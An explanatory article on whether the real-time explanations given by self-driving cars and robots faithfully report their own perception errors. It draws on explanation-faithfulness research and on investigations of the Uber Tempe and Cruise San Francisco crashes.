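# Faithfulness of real-time explanations by autonomous systems to their own perception errors

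## What it means for an explanation to be faithful when perception is wrong

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car or a household robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Some also explain their actions as they act, through speech, on-screen text or a picture of what their sensors have detected. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a study of how passengers respond to such messages, broadly defines an explanation as information that people can understand and that offers a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome.

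An autonomous car may brake for a pedestrian who does not exist, or drive through a red light that its software has labelled green. A faithful explanation of either action has to include the perception error, because the car acted on it. An explanation that describes the street as a person would see it leaves the error out, and often sounds more sensible as a result.

### From sensor data to explanation

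As a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing where it will stop, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings many times a second. The perception system turns these readings into objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the result as a digital three-dimensional representation of the environment. One entry might be "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, walking left to right". The entries make up the percept, the system's record of what is in the scene, which may be wrong. The planner, which chooses the path and speed, uses the percept to plan a stop before the crossing. Other software converts the plan into a brake command, and an explanation component displays "Stopping for a pedestrian".

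The planner gets its information about the street only from the percept, so an error there affects everything downstream. If a pedestrian is on the crossing but the percept has no entry for her, she is a missed object. The planner keeps the car at speed, and the true reason it did not slow down is that the percept showed a clear path. In a misclassification, the entry exists but has the wrong label. If a pedestrian is labeled "cyclist", the planner may predict a much faster crossing than the one that follows. A phantom object is an entry for something that isn't there, and the car brakes on an empty road. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) attributes misclassifications to noise, degraded sensors, bad weather, unusual road scenes and gaps in training. Light and location also matter, according to *Explaining Unreliable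 Perception in Automated Driving* (2025).

This chain of separate components is called a modular design. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that engineers can trace an error in a modular system to the module where it arose, although the error also accumulates as it passes through later modules. The alternative is an end-to-end network, which maps sensor readings directly to driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing such networks. An end-to-end network can also get the colour of a light wrong, but it need not keep a list of labelled objects that an explanation component could read out.

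Where a backup safety system can brake or override the planner, a stop may have nothing to do with the planner's percept, and an explanation drawn from that percept would then give the wrong cause. Many vehicles have some check on the main driving software. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, describes an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes. The system that talks to riders may also have no connection to the percept. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces a voice assistant that runs separately from the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. Waymo offers it for cabin controls, journey information and general questions, so the lack of access is not a defect. But if a rider asked it why the car had just braked, any specific answer would be a guess.

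### Faithful, accurate and plausible explanations

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper credits the distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and criticizes researchers for conflating the two, often without stating which one they had measured.

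A car or robot also has a physical scene in front of it, and this calls for a third term. The definitions, for a machine that acts, are as follows:

- A **faithful** explanation names what actually caused the action inside the machine.
- An **accurate** explanation is true of the road or room outside the machine.
- A **plausible** explanation is one that a listener finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful or accurate.

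Philosophers of action have long drawn a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates it with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has betrayed him. No fact about Desdemona favours the killing. The supposed betrayal motivates Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains his act. Philosophers call these "error cases", and they disagree about whether a falsehood can be anyone's reason at all. For a machine, the dispute becomes a question of wording. "The light is green" presents the percept as a fact about the road, while "The perception system labelled the light green" reports the same cause and remains true whatever colour the light was.

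*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses the second kind of wording in a design for a remotely operated site. A rover is heading for waypoint B when its software interprets some sensor data as an obstacle, forms the belief that an obstacle lies ahead, and reroutes to waypoint C. An operator who asks why would get an answer beginning "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle ahead of me", with an image to check. If there is no obstacle, the answer is still faithful, and the operator can use the image to discover the error. The example is a proposal that nobody has tested on operators, but it shows that a machine can faithfully explain a decision based on a perception error without saying anything false.

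Plausibility is the easiest of the three properties to obtain. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the decisions do not depend on the process that produces the explanations. Training rewards the generator for sentences that resemble what a person would write, but does not guarantee that they are faithful. In another of their examples, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning.

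### Why correct perception hides the difference

When perception is right and the scene contains one obvious reason to act, faithfulness, accuracy and plausibility coincide. If a pedestrian is on the crossing, the percept has an entry for her, and the planner stops because of that entry, then "Stopping for a pedestrian" has all three properties. Any onlooker would give the same reason, so nobody can tell from the sentence whether the explanation component used the percept or derived the reason from the scene independently.

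An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a car makes 100 stops, and its percept is correct in 98 of them. In the other two, the car labels a post at the kerb as a pedestrian and stops for it. One narrator program reads out the percept that caused each stop. A second has its own camera and no connection to the car's software, and it describes whatever on the road would give a sensible driver cause to stop. On the two mistaken stops, the second narrator outputs something like "Stopping at the crossing", because there is a crossing and no pedestrian.

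The second narrator watches the road and never reads the car's state, yet it names the car's actual reason for 98 of the 100 stops. An examiner who draws 20 stops at random has about a 64 per cent chance of missing both stops with perception errors, and would then find the two narrators identical. Scoring the sentences against what people see in the video is worse, because it ranks the unfaithful narrator first. The road-watching narrator scores 100, while the one that reads the percept scores 98 because it twice named a pedestrian who was not there. Only the two stops with perception errors separate the narrators correctly, because the road-watching narrator gives the car's actual reason for neither of them.

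Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same conclusion about language models by argument. They hold that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided answers, because an explanation method has to cover a model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones, and human answers bring in ideas of what the model should have done. Driving research still uses such answers. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a model's actions and reasons against human annotations and sorts the results by whether each was correct. In one case, the model correctly predicts a right turn and gives "no lane on the right" as a reason. The annotation shows that this reason is wrong about the road, but not whether it misstates why the model predicted the turn. The paper also includes scenes that the annotators labeled incorrectly.

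An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model worked. A passenger display could help people in the same way and still be unfaithful.

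They also propose measuring the degree of faithfulness, including within particular regions of the input, rather than treating it as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. The inputs that cause perception errors form one such region. The road-watching narrator is 98 per cent faithful over all the stops but not faithful at all when perception is wrong, which is when a passenger most needs it to be, so the overall figure is of little use for safety.

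An explanation can be unfaithful even when perception is correct. For example, if a red light and a pedestrian are both ahead, the explanation may cite the pedestrian when the planner stopped for the light. Because both are present, comparing the explanation with the road scene will not reveal the error.

### The four-way table and the red light

Atakishiyev and colleagues classify explanations of driving by whether the action was correct and whether the explanation was correct. All but one of their examples come from a trial in which they asked a separate video question-answering model about short driving videos. For the remaining example, an incorrect action with a correct explanation, they wrote the desired answer themselves.

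| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct action** | The car drives properly and the model gives the evident reason | The car turns right; in reply to a question about why it is turning left, the model supplies a reason for a left turn |
| **Incorrect action** | The car passes a red light; the explanation is that it made a mistake and should have stopped | The car passes a red light; the explanation is that the light was turning green |

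They call the last case the most undesirable because the car behaves unsafely and the explanation gives no sign of it. That seems right for a passenger who trusts the explanation. But "correct" in this table means accurate when checked against the actual road scene. The model received a video and a question, with no record of what the car perceived.

Suppose a car runs a red light and gives the explanation "the light is green." The explanation is false, but whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the car. If the perception system detected the light and labelled it green, the explanation is faithful because it reports the misclassification the planner acted on. If the perception system missed the light altogether, the explanation is unfaithful because no green light played a part in the decision. It is also unfaithful if the perception system correctly detected a red light and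 the planner drove on anyway, and in that case it would lead an engineer to look for the fault in the perception system instead of the planner.

Atakishiyev and colleagues prefer the answer that the car should have stopped because the light was red, and they suggest that it would help engineers find the fault in the perception system. This answer is accurate in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. Engineers would learn from it that there was a fault, but the same answer would apply to a planner error, because it states what the car should have done and leaves out what the car perceived.

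In a clearer example from the same paper, researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35-mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a display reading "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have let a passenger or backup driver understand the acceleration and intervene. The suggestion is sensible, but the displayed sentence would be false. It would therefore belong in the bottom right cell of the four-way table, with the green light, even though it would do exactly what they want from an explanation of an incorrect action. A table that recorded faithfulness and accuracy separately would distinguish these cases.

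If the car had registered green in the red-light trial, the video model's explanation would have matched the cause only by luck, because the model had no access to what the car perceived. A single matching sentence is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. One also has to know whether the sentence would have changed if the percept had been different.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test changes the thing an explanation names and checks whether the action changes. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce a case from earlier work in which editing a pedestrian out of an image of a street scene changes the driving model's output from "Stop" to "Go". The pedestrian was a cause of the stop, so an explanation that named the pedestrian passes the test.

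*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness by how a model's explanation responds to a change in its input. A model receives an input *X* and returns a decision *Y* and an explanation *Z*. A change Δ to the input produces *X′*, *Y′* and *Z′*. The explanation counts as faithful if *Z′* mentions the change exactly when the change altered the decision (*Y* ≠ *Y′*). For example, the change might add a pedestrian to an empty crossing. The explanation passes if the car now stops and the explanation mentions her, or if the car drives as before and the explanation leaves her out. It fails if the car stops for her but displays "Stopping for traffic", or if the car keeps the same speed and gives her as the reason.

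To test an explanation that involves a perception error, the tester has to edit the system's percept, since a phantom pedestrian cannot be removed from the road. The tester deletes the phantom from the percept and runs the planner again. If the car then drives on, the phantom caused the stop. For a misclassification, the tester corrects the label. For a missed object, the tester adds it to the percept and checks whether the planner would have braked. These tests are straightforward if a modular system has stored its object list. An end-to-end network may have no such list, so the tester has to change the sensor data and infer the cause from the result.

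Changing the road itself can still disprove an explanation. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* describes a test car that stopped, apparently for a traffic cone. When researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again in the same place, which ruled out the plausible explanation that the cone was the reason.

The test has weaknesses. If a car faces both a red light and a pedestrian, and either would be enough to stop it, removing the pedestrian changes nothing even if the planner took her into account. Erasure tests of this type assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but decline to endorse. An edited image may also differ from the original in ways the editor did not intend. Finally, a test of behaviour can show that something affected what the car did, but not how it did so.

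For these reasons, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, also finds no agreed definition. It uses a practical substitute, part of which is to insert altered reasoning and check whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes.

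There is more agreement that, at minimum, a check must be able to refute the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an older finding that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when someone randomises the model's weights. The road-watching narrator fails this standard because it would produce the same words for the same street and the same stop even if an engineer replaced the car's whole planner.

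### What real time adds

Engineers can run these tests on recorded data without time pressure, but an explanation given during the drive has to arrive while it is still useful. Atakishiyev and colleagues allow milliseconds for feedback about a sudden obstacle, seconds for reports of what the car has detected, and up to minutes for the reasons behind a route. Speech is too slow for the first. At a normal rate of about 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds, during which a car at 35 mph covers about 60 metres. Atakishiyev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts, who gave drivers either seven seconds' notice to take over from the automation or four, all of which a ten-word spoken sentence would use up. Drivers given four seconds reacted faster but took over less well.

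The car's percept keeps changing while the car explains a decision. An object labeled "pedestrian" when the planner braked may be labeled "cyclist" a moment later, or may no longer be detected. An explanation component that reads the current percept will then name something that played no part in the decision, even though it has full access to the car's state. To stay faithful, it has to save the percept from the moment of the decision.

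*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that every participant in its user study preferred to hear the explanation before the manoeuvre. This preference makes faithfulness harder, because an early explanation can only give the reason for a plan, and a new percept may cancel the plan before the car carries it out.

The car also cannot normally report that it is misreading the light while it is doing so. If its software had the information that the light was red, and the planner was working properly, the car would have stopped. An investigator can report the error afterwards, and a second system with its own view of the road might report it immediately, but the component that made the error can at best report what it perceived, and the listener has to compare that with the road.

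Some listeners can check an explanation against the road. A safety driver who sees a red light and reads "green light, proceeding" has grounds to brake. Zewe (2026) reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the developers of CW-Net, a planner that works through named concepts, tested its explanations partly with safety drivers. A passenger in the back seat who is looking at a phone can't tell a faithful report of a wrong percept from a report of a right one, unless the display also shows how certain the detection was or gives the passenger some reason to look up.

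## The Tempe and San Francisco crashes: what the cars' records showed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car gave the operator no explanation of what it was doing, but its records show what a faithful explanation would have had to contain. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

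### Tempe: a label that kept changing

Uber's software labelled each object it tracked as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal associated with the label. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. In an example from NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, the software has just relabelled an object in a traffic lane as a bicycle and predicts that it will move along the lane with the traffic. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

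| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | Treated her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Dropped the history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | Dropped the history at each change |
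| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Dropped the history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Predicted a collision and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Herzberg was walking from left to right, towards the car's lane, but the software discarded her movement history each time it gave her a new label. Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software got her path wrong because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Saying that the car mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle is true of some moments but explains little, since the software also got her direction wrong or treated her as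 standing still.

Correctly labelling Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict their crossing only from their measured movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with newer software, which labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The newer software kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer held back emergency braking. The simulation is a kind of counterfactual test, but it cannot show which of these changes would have saved her because it tested them all together.

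Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay for situations where avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than it allowed the software to use, a limit of about 0.7 g. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, so the software used the second to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over. The software did not alert her when the second began. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. For such cases, Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard.

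The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.18 seconds later. She was probably reacting to what she saw rather than to the sound, because she had looked up about a second before impact. Until then she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

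### What a narrator could have told the operator

While the car was moving, the operator's tablet displayed the route and the car's progress along it. The car had no spoken narration. The table below shows what two narrators might have said, in sentences invented to fit the NTSB's timeline. As in the earlier example of the 100 stops, one narrator reads out the car's own data and the other describes the road.

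| Seconds before impact | Reading the percept | Describing the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | "Vehicle in the left lane. Keeping speed." | "Person crossing ahead." |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle in the left lane. Keeping speed." | "Person with a bicycle, coming into our lane." |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle in our lane. Braking on hold." | "Slowing for a person crossing." |

Drivers take roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research cited in the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the San Francisco crash. Cruise (2024) filed that analysis with a California regulator. The NTSB calculated that full braking about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped the Uber car in time. On those figures, a distracted operator needed a warning 4 to 5 seconds before impact.

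The real deadline was probably somewhat later. With the 0.92 g of braking that police measured at the site, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 70 feet to stop, roughly the distance this one covered in its last 1.2 seconds. Slowing down without stopping could also have helped. Volvo simulated the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations because the lower speed gave her time to walk clear.

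If the car had announced "Person crossing ahead" 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg might have survived. The warning takes little more than a second to say, and it would have given an operator looking at a phone a reason to look up. "Vehicle in the left lane" would not, because there is often a vehicle in the left lane. Only an operator already watching the road could have compared that message with the woman on foot and realised that the car was not going to brake.

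The comparison favors the road-describing narrator because it assumes good night vision. In the recordings from the car's forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, so a narrator relying on that video could not have reported her at 3.9 or 2.5 seconds. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably better there than the video suggests.

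Its last sentence would also have been false, because the car was slowing slightly at 1.2 seconds for a right turn planned at the next intersection. A narrator that observed a slowing car and a pedestrian would naturally connect the two. An operator who believed that sentence might have left the braking to the car while the software was suppressing it. The percept-reading narrator would have reported the braking accurately, but too late for her to do much with the information.

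Here the unfaithful narrator gives a better warning than the faithful one, even though its explanation is worse. A simple alarm would have worked as well as either narrator. In Volvo's simulation, the standard collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, with no explanation.

### San Francisco: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

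Unlike the Uber car, the robotaxi labelled the pedestrian correctly at first. Its software detected her 38 seconds before the impact and was still tracking her when the Nissan struck her. Tracking then became intermittent, and the last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. After that, the software registered an unidentified object and a patch of occupied road. The car braked because of the occupied road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis by a safety engineer, attributes the emergency braking to a presumption that whatever was there might be a person.

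After the impact, separate collision software used tracking data from the moments just before to estimate which part of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar detected almost nothing of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. From this poor track, the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. It therefore started an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic before it parks, rather than the more severe emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

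The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for that lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped and looked for another. According to Exponent, two errors led to the dragging, and correcting either one would apparently have kept the car where it was.

"Pulling over after a side impact" would have been a faithful, if limited, explanation, because it names the category the software used and the manoeuvre that followed. But it would also have been false about the collision and dangerously reassuring. A side impact suggests a scrape with another vehicle, after which a careful driver would pull over, so anyone who heard the explanation without seeing the street would have had good reason to let the car continue.

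Exponent's findings contradict the familiar explanation that the car drove on because it had failed to recognise a person. Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so the car would have responded the same way if it had correctly labelled the person a "pedestrian". If it had recorded the point of impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop instead of pulling over. Outsiders cannot fully verify this analysis, because Cruise commissioned it, supplied its data and published it with much of the collision protocol blacked out.

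The car had no passenger to hear an explanation, but Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to assess a message. Koopman argues that a car that has probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move until remote staff allow it. Staff connected to the car's video and audio within 5 seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps, although the lawyers who later investigated could not interview that person. Staff would have received a message about a side impact at the same time as evidence of something much worse.

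The car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, and again a faithful explanation would have concealed the person underneath. Her body was resisting the car's movement, which made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software interpreted the mismatch as a loss of driving capability and stopped the car. "Stopping because of a wheel-speed fault" would have accurately described the software's reason, but it would have sent a technician to look at the wheel. The car could not have faithfully reported that it was stopping because someone was trapped, since the software had not registered a trapped person. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them.

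Cruise's staff then gave an incorrect account of their own. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The team did not yet know about the second movement, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose review is part of the Cruise filing. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees had been told about it. The firm concluded that Cruise played or tried to play the regulators a full video of the crash and left them to notice the dragging for themselves. Several of the meetings had connection problems. Cruise says that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits partly because the company failed to disclose the second movement.

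### Why one label is too little

Shortly before impact, both cars had detected an object they had not identified. Detecting occupied road space was enough to make the Cruise car brake, since the object might be a person. The Uber car treated an object labeled "other" as stationary, and its planner could ignore the object unless it was in the way. "Unidentified object ahead" would have faithfully described what either car perceived, but a listener could not have told from it whether the car was about to brake. That depended on the rule connecting perception to action, so the explanation has to include the rule.

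A faithful explanation also has to include the label's history. "Bicycle in the left lane" doesn't show that in the preceding three seconds the software had switched several times between labelling the same object a vehicle and "other". The Cruise record contained an even clearer sign of trouble, because a pedestrian whom the car had been tracking for more than half a minute disappeared from its perception just before something hit the car. Koopman describes the car as having in effect forgotten her. "Side impact" omits this history, though most people who knew it would stop and look under the car.

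It is harder to tell from the label alone how uncertain the software was. The Uber software listed Herzberg as stationary at 5.2 seconds because it could not determine her speed and "stationary" was the default. Likewise, the Cruise software inferred a side impact from a brief detection of one leg. A narrator that reads out such entries as plain facts presents guesses as measurements. In the Uber case, "Unknown object, speed not measured, assumed stationary" would be just as faithful and far less reassuring.

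A fuller explanation takes longer to deliver. At 2.5 seconds before the Tempe impact, it might have been "Bicycle in the left lane, label unstable for three seconds, earlier positions discarded, assumed to be following the lane, not braking." Saying that at a normal rate takes more than 8 seconds, longer than the time from first detection to impact. The car could store it for investigators, but the operator would have needed something much shorter, such as "Unclear object ahead, take over", triggered by the changes in the label. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. If a monitor had flagged the label as unreliable then, a two-second warning could have ended about two seconds before impact.

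Operators would have been more likely to act on the warning if labels rarely changed for harmless objects. If the warning had appeared for every bush and parked bicycle on the route, they would soon have learned to ignore it. Uber had already accepted a one-second delay in emergency braking because its software produced too many false alarms.

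## Explanations written by a separate model that watches the road

In many real systems, one network drives, or predicts how a driver would act, and another produces the explanations. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and influential example. It distinguishes rationalizations, which justify a car's behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. The system was designed to produce introspective explanations.

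### Reasons written from dashcam video

Kim and colleagues created a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) to give text generators examples of driving with reasons attached. It covers 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 77 hours. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to hire workers who knew US driving rules, and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. For each action, a worker marked the start and end, described what the driver did ("The car is moving into the left lane"), and entered the reason in a separate box ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The dataset has more than 26,000 pairs of descriptions and reasons.

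Observers supplied all of the reasons, and none came from the drivers or a driving network. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these annotations are rationalizations and that there is currently no way to collect a controller's real reasons from people.

Much of what annotators write can also be guessed from the action. The researchers had two workers annotate the same 998 videos and compared their wording using CIDEr, a score that gives extra weight to distinctive phrases. In 165 clips where both workers described the action in identical words, comparing their reasons gave a score of 200.72. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 136.72, about two thirds as much. Cars stop for a fairly small number of reasons, so a generator that has learned the common ones will often sound right.

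Suppose a driving network slows for a red light at a crossing where a woman is walking, but her presence has no effect on its output. Annotators who watch similar scenes write "because a pedestrian is crossing", so training rewards the explanation model for producing that sentence. The passenger hears that the car is giving way to the woman. If the light turns green while she is still crossing, the car will drive on. The explanation is plausible and accurate about the road, but it hides the perception error while someone could still intervene.

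### Tying the words to the driving network

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of mismatch by linking the generator to the driving network, which they call the controller. The controller receives the latest four dashcam frames along with measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts an acceleration and a change of course. It divides the image into a grid of 240 regions and combines them as

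*y* = Σ *αᵢxᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is a list of numbers encoding region *i*, and *αᵢ* is the attention weight on that region. The weights add up to 1, and a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The controller has no list of labelled objects.

The researchers trained the controller first, then froze it while training the generator, so the words could not affect the driving. They compared three versions, all of which gave the generator the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Human judges rated the output for 250 randomly chosen clips. An explanation or description counted as correct if at least two of three judges found no error in it.

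| Link to the controller's attention | How it works | Reasons rated correct | Descriptions rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The generator uses the regions as the controller has weighted them | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak | The generator has its own attention map, with a training penalty for departing from the controller's | 66.0% | 93.5% |
| None | The generator has its own attention map and no penalty | 64.0% | 92.8% |

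In the ratings of the reasons, the weakly linked version beat the unlinked one by five clips out of 250. Each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the ratings do not establish that the link helped. The weakly linked version's CIDEr score is more clearly ahead, at 69.5 against 66.1 for the strong link and 62.0 for none, but CIDEr measures how closely the generated reasons resemble the annotators' reasons. Kim and colleagues describe the gain as one in plausibility from a human perspective.

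The strongly linked version, which depends most on the controller, had the lowest ratings. The researchers suggest that the controller gives weight to places where a stop sign could be, which may confuse the generator when no sign is there. If the researchers are right, the judges marked some sentences down because those sentences reflected what the controller was doing. Scoring against the video has the same bias here as in the example of the 100 stops.

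A more basic problem with the ratings is that a person, not the controller, was driving the car in the videos. At the setting used for both linked versions, the controller's predicted acceleration differed from the driver's by an average of 2.68 metres per second squared, roughly the deceleration of ordinary braking. A judge could therefore approve the explanation "because the light is red" for a clip in which the driver stopped but the controller would have kept going.

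### What shared attention can repair

Linking the attention maps helps in some cases. In one clip, the controller gave weight to the vehicle in front, and the linked versions produced reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unlinked version gave the vehicle little weight and produced "because it's turning to the right". Similarly, if the controller gives almost no weight to the region containing a pedestrian, a strongly linked generator has little information it could use to mention her.

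The weak link offers less protection. Its penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

*D* = Σ *αᵢ* log(*αᵢ* / *βᵢ*)

Here *α* is the controller's map and *β* is the generator's. The penalty *D* is zero when the maps match. It can grow without limit if the generator neglects a region that holds a fifth of the controller's attention, but it is only about 0.22 if the generator puts a fifth of its own attention on a region the controller ignored and otherwise matches the controller's proportions. A generator that picks out a pedestrian whom the controller ignored therefore incurs only a limited penalty, and naming her may improve its score for matching the annotators.

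Neither link handles misclassification properly, because an attention map shows where the network put its weight but not how it classified the object. If both maps put 30 per cent of their weight on a cyclist, the penalty for that region is zero, even if the controller responds to the cyclist as it would to a parked car. In Tempe, a heat map could have highlighted Elaine Herzberg throughout without showing any of the changes in how the system classified her.

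The strong link passes along the weighted image features, which contain more than location, so an error in them might carry over into the text. But the generator learns to turn those features into the annotators' words. If the features still contain enough information to recover the correct object, training pushes the generator to name it, regardless of how the controller used the features.

A highlighted region may not have affected the driving. Kim and colleagues note that a filter from earlier work removes about 60 per cent of the highlighted pixels by keeping only regions with a causal effect on the output, but they left the filter for future research. The map also omits the controller's other inputs, such as speed.

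### Explainers that answer questions

*Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2023) paired a simulated car with a question-answering model that had no link to the driving agent. The agent learned by trial and error in the CARLA simulator, with a penalty of 200 points for a collision or for leaving the road. The question-answering model received one camera frame and a question, such as "Why is the car turning to the left?", and picked an answer from about 1,000 candidates. These included five answers that the researchers had added, one for each of five driving actions.

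The model chose the right answer for 80 of 100 test frames. It failed on all 20 ordinary left turns, mostly by treating them as right turns. The score is hard to interpret because each question had exactly one right answer, so a lookup table with no camera would have scored 100. The researchers took training frames only from stretches where the car had followed its route safely, so the training data contained no examples of mistakes.

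The answers are also a poor guide to why the agent acted. For a left turn at a T-junction, the approved reason was that there was no obstacle on the right and the turn was safe. According to the paper, the agent drove using points along a planned route and its own speed, lateral position and heading. It could not have detected an obstacle from these inputs, and the route already determined which way it would turn. An answer could therefore be marked correct even if it cited something the agent could not detect. Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that explanations produced independently of the agent may not reflect its real decision-making.

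In later experiments, they questioned larger vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, about recorded scenes. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, the model LLaVA gave reasonable answers to ordinary questions about five real driving scenes but failed when the question misdescribed the car's action. In one scene, the car was going straight through a green light, past a sign prohibiting right turns. When asked about a right turn, the model did not point out that the car wasn't turning right.

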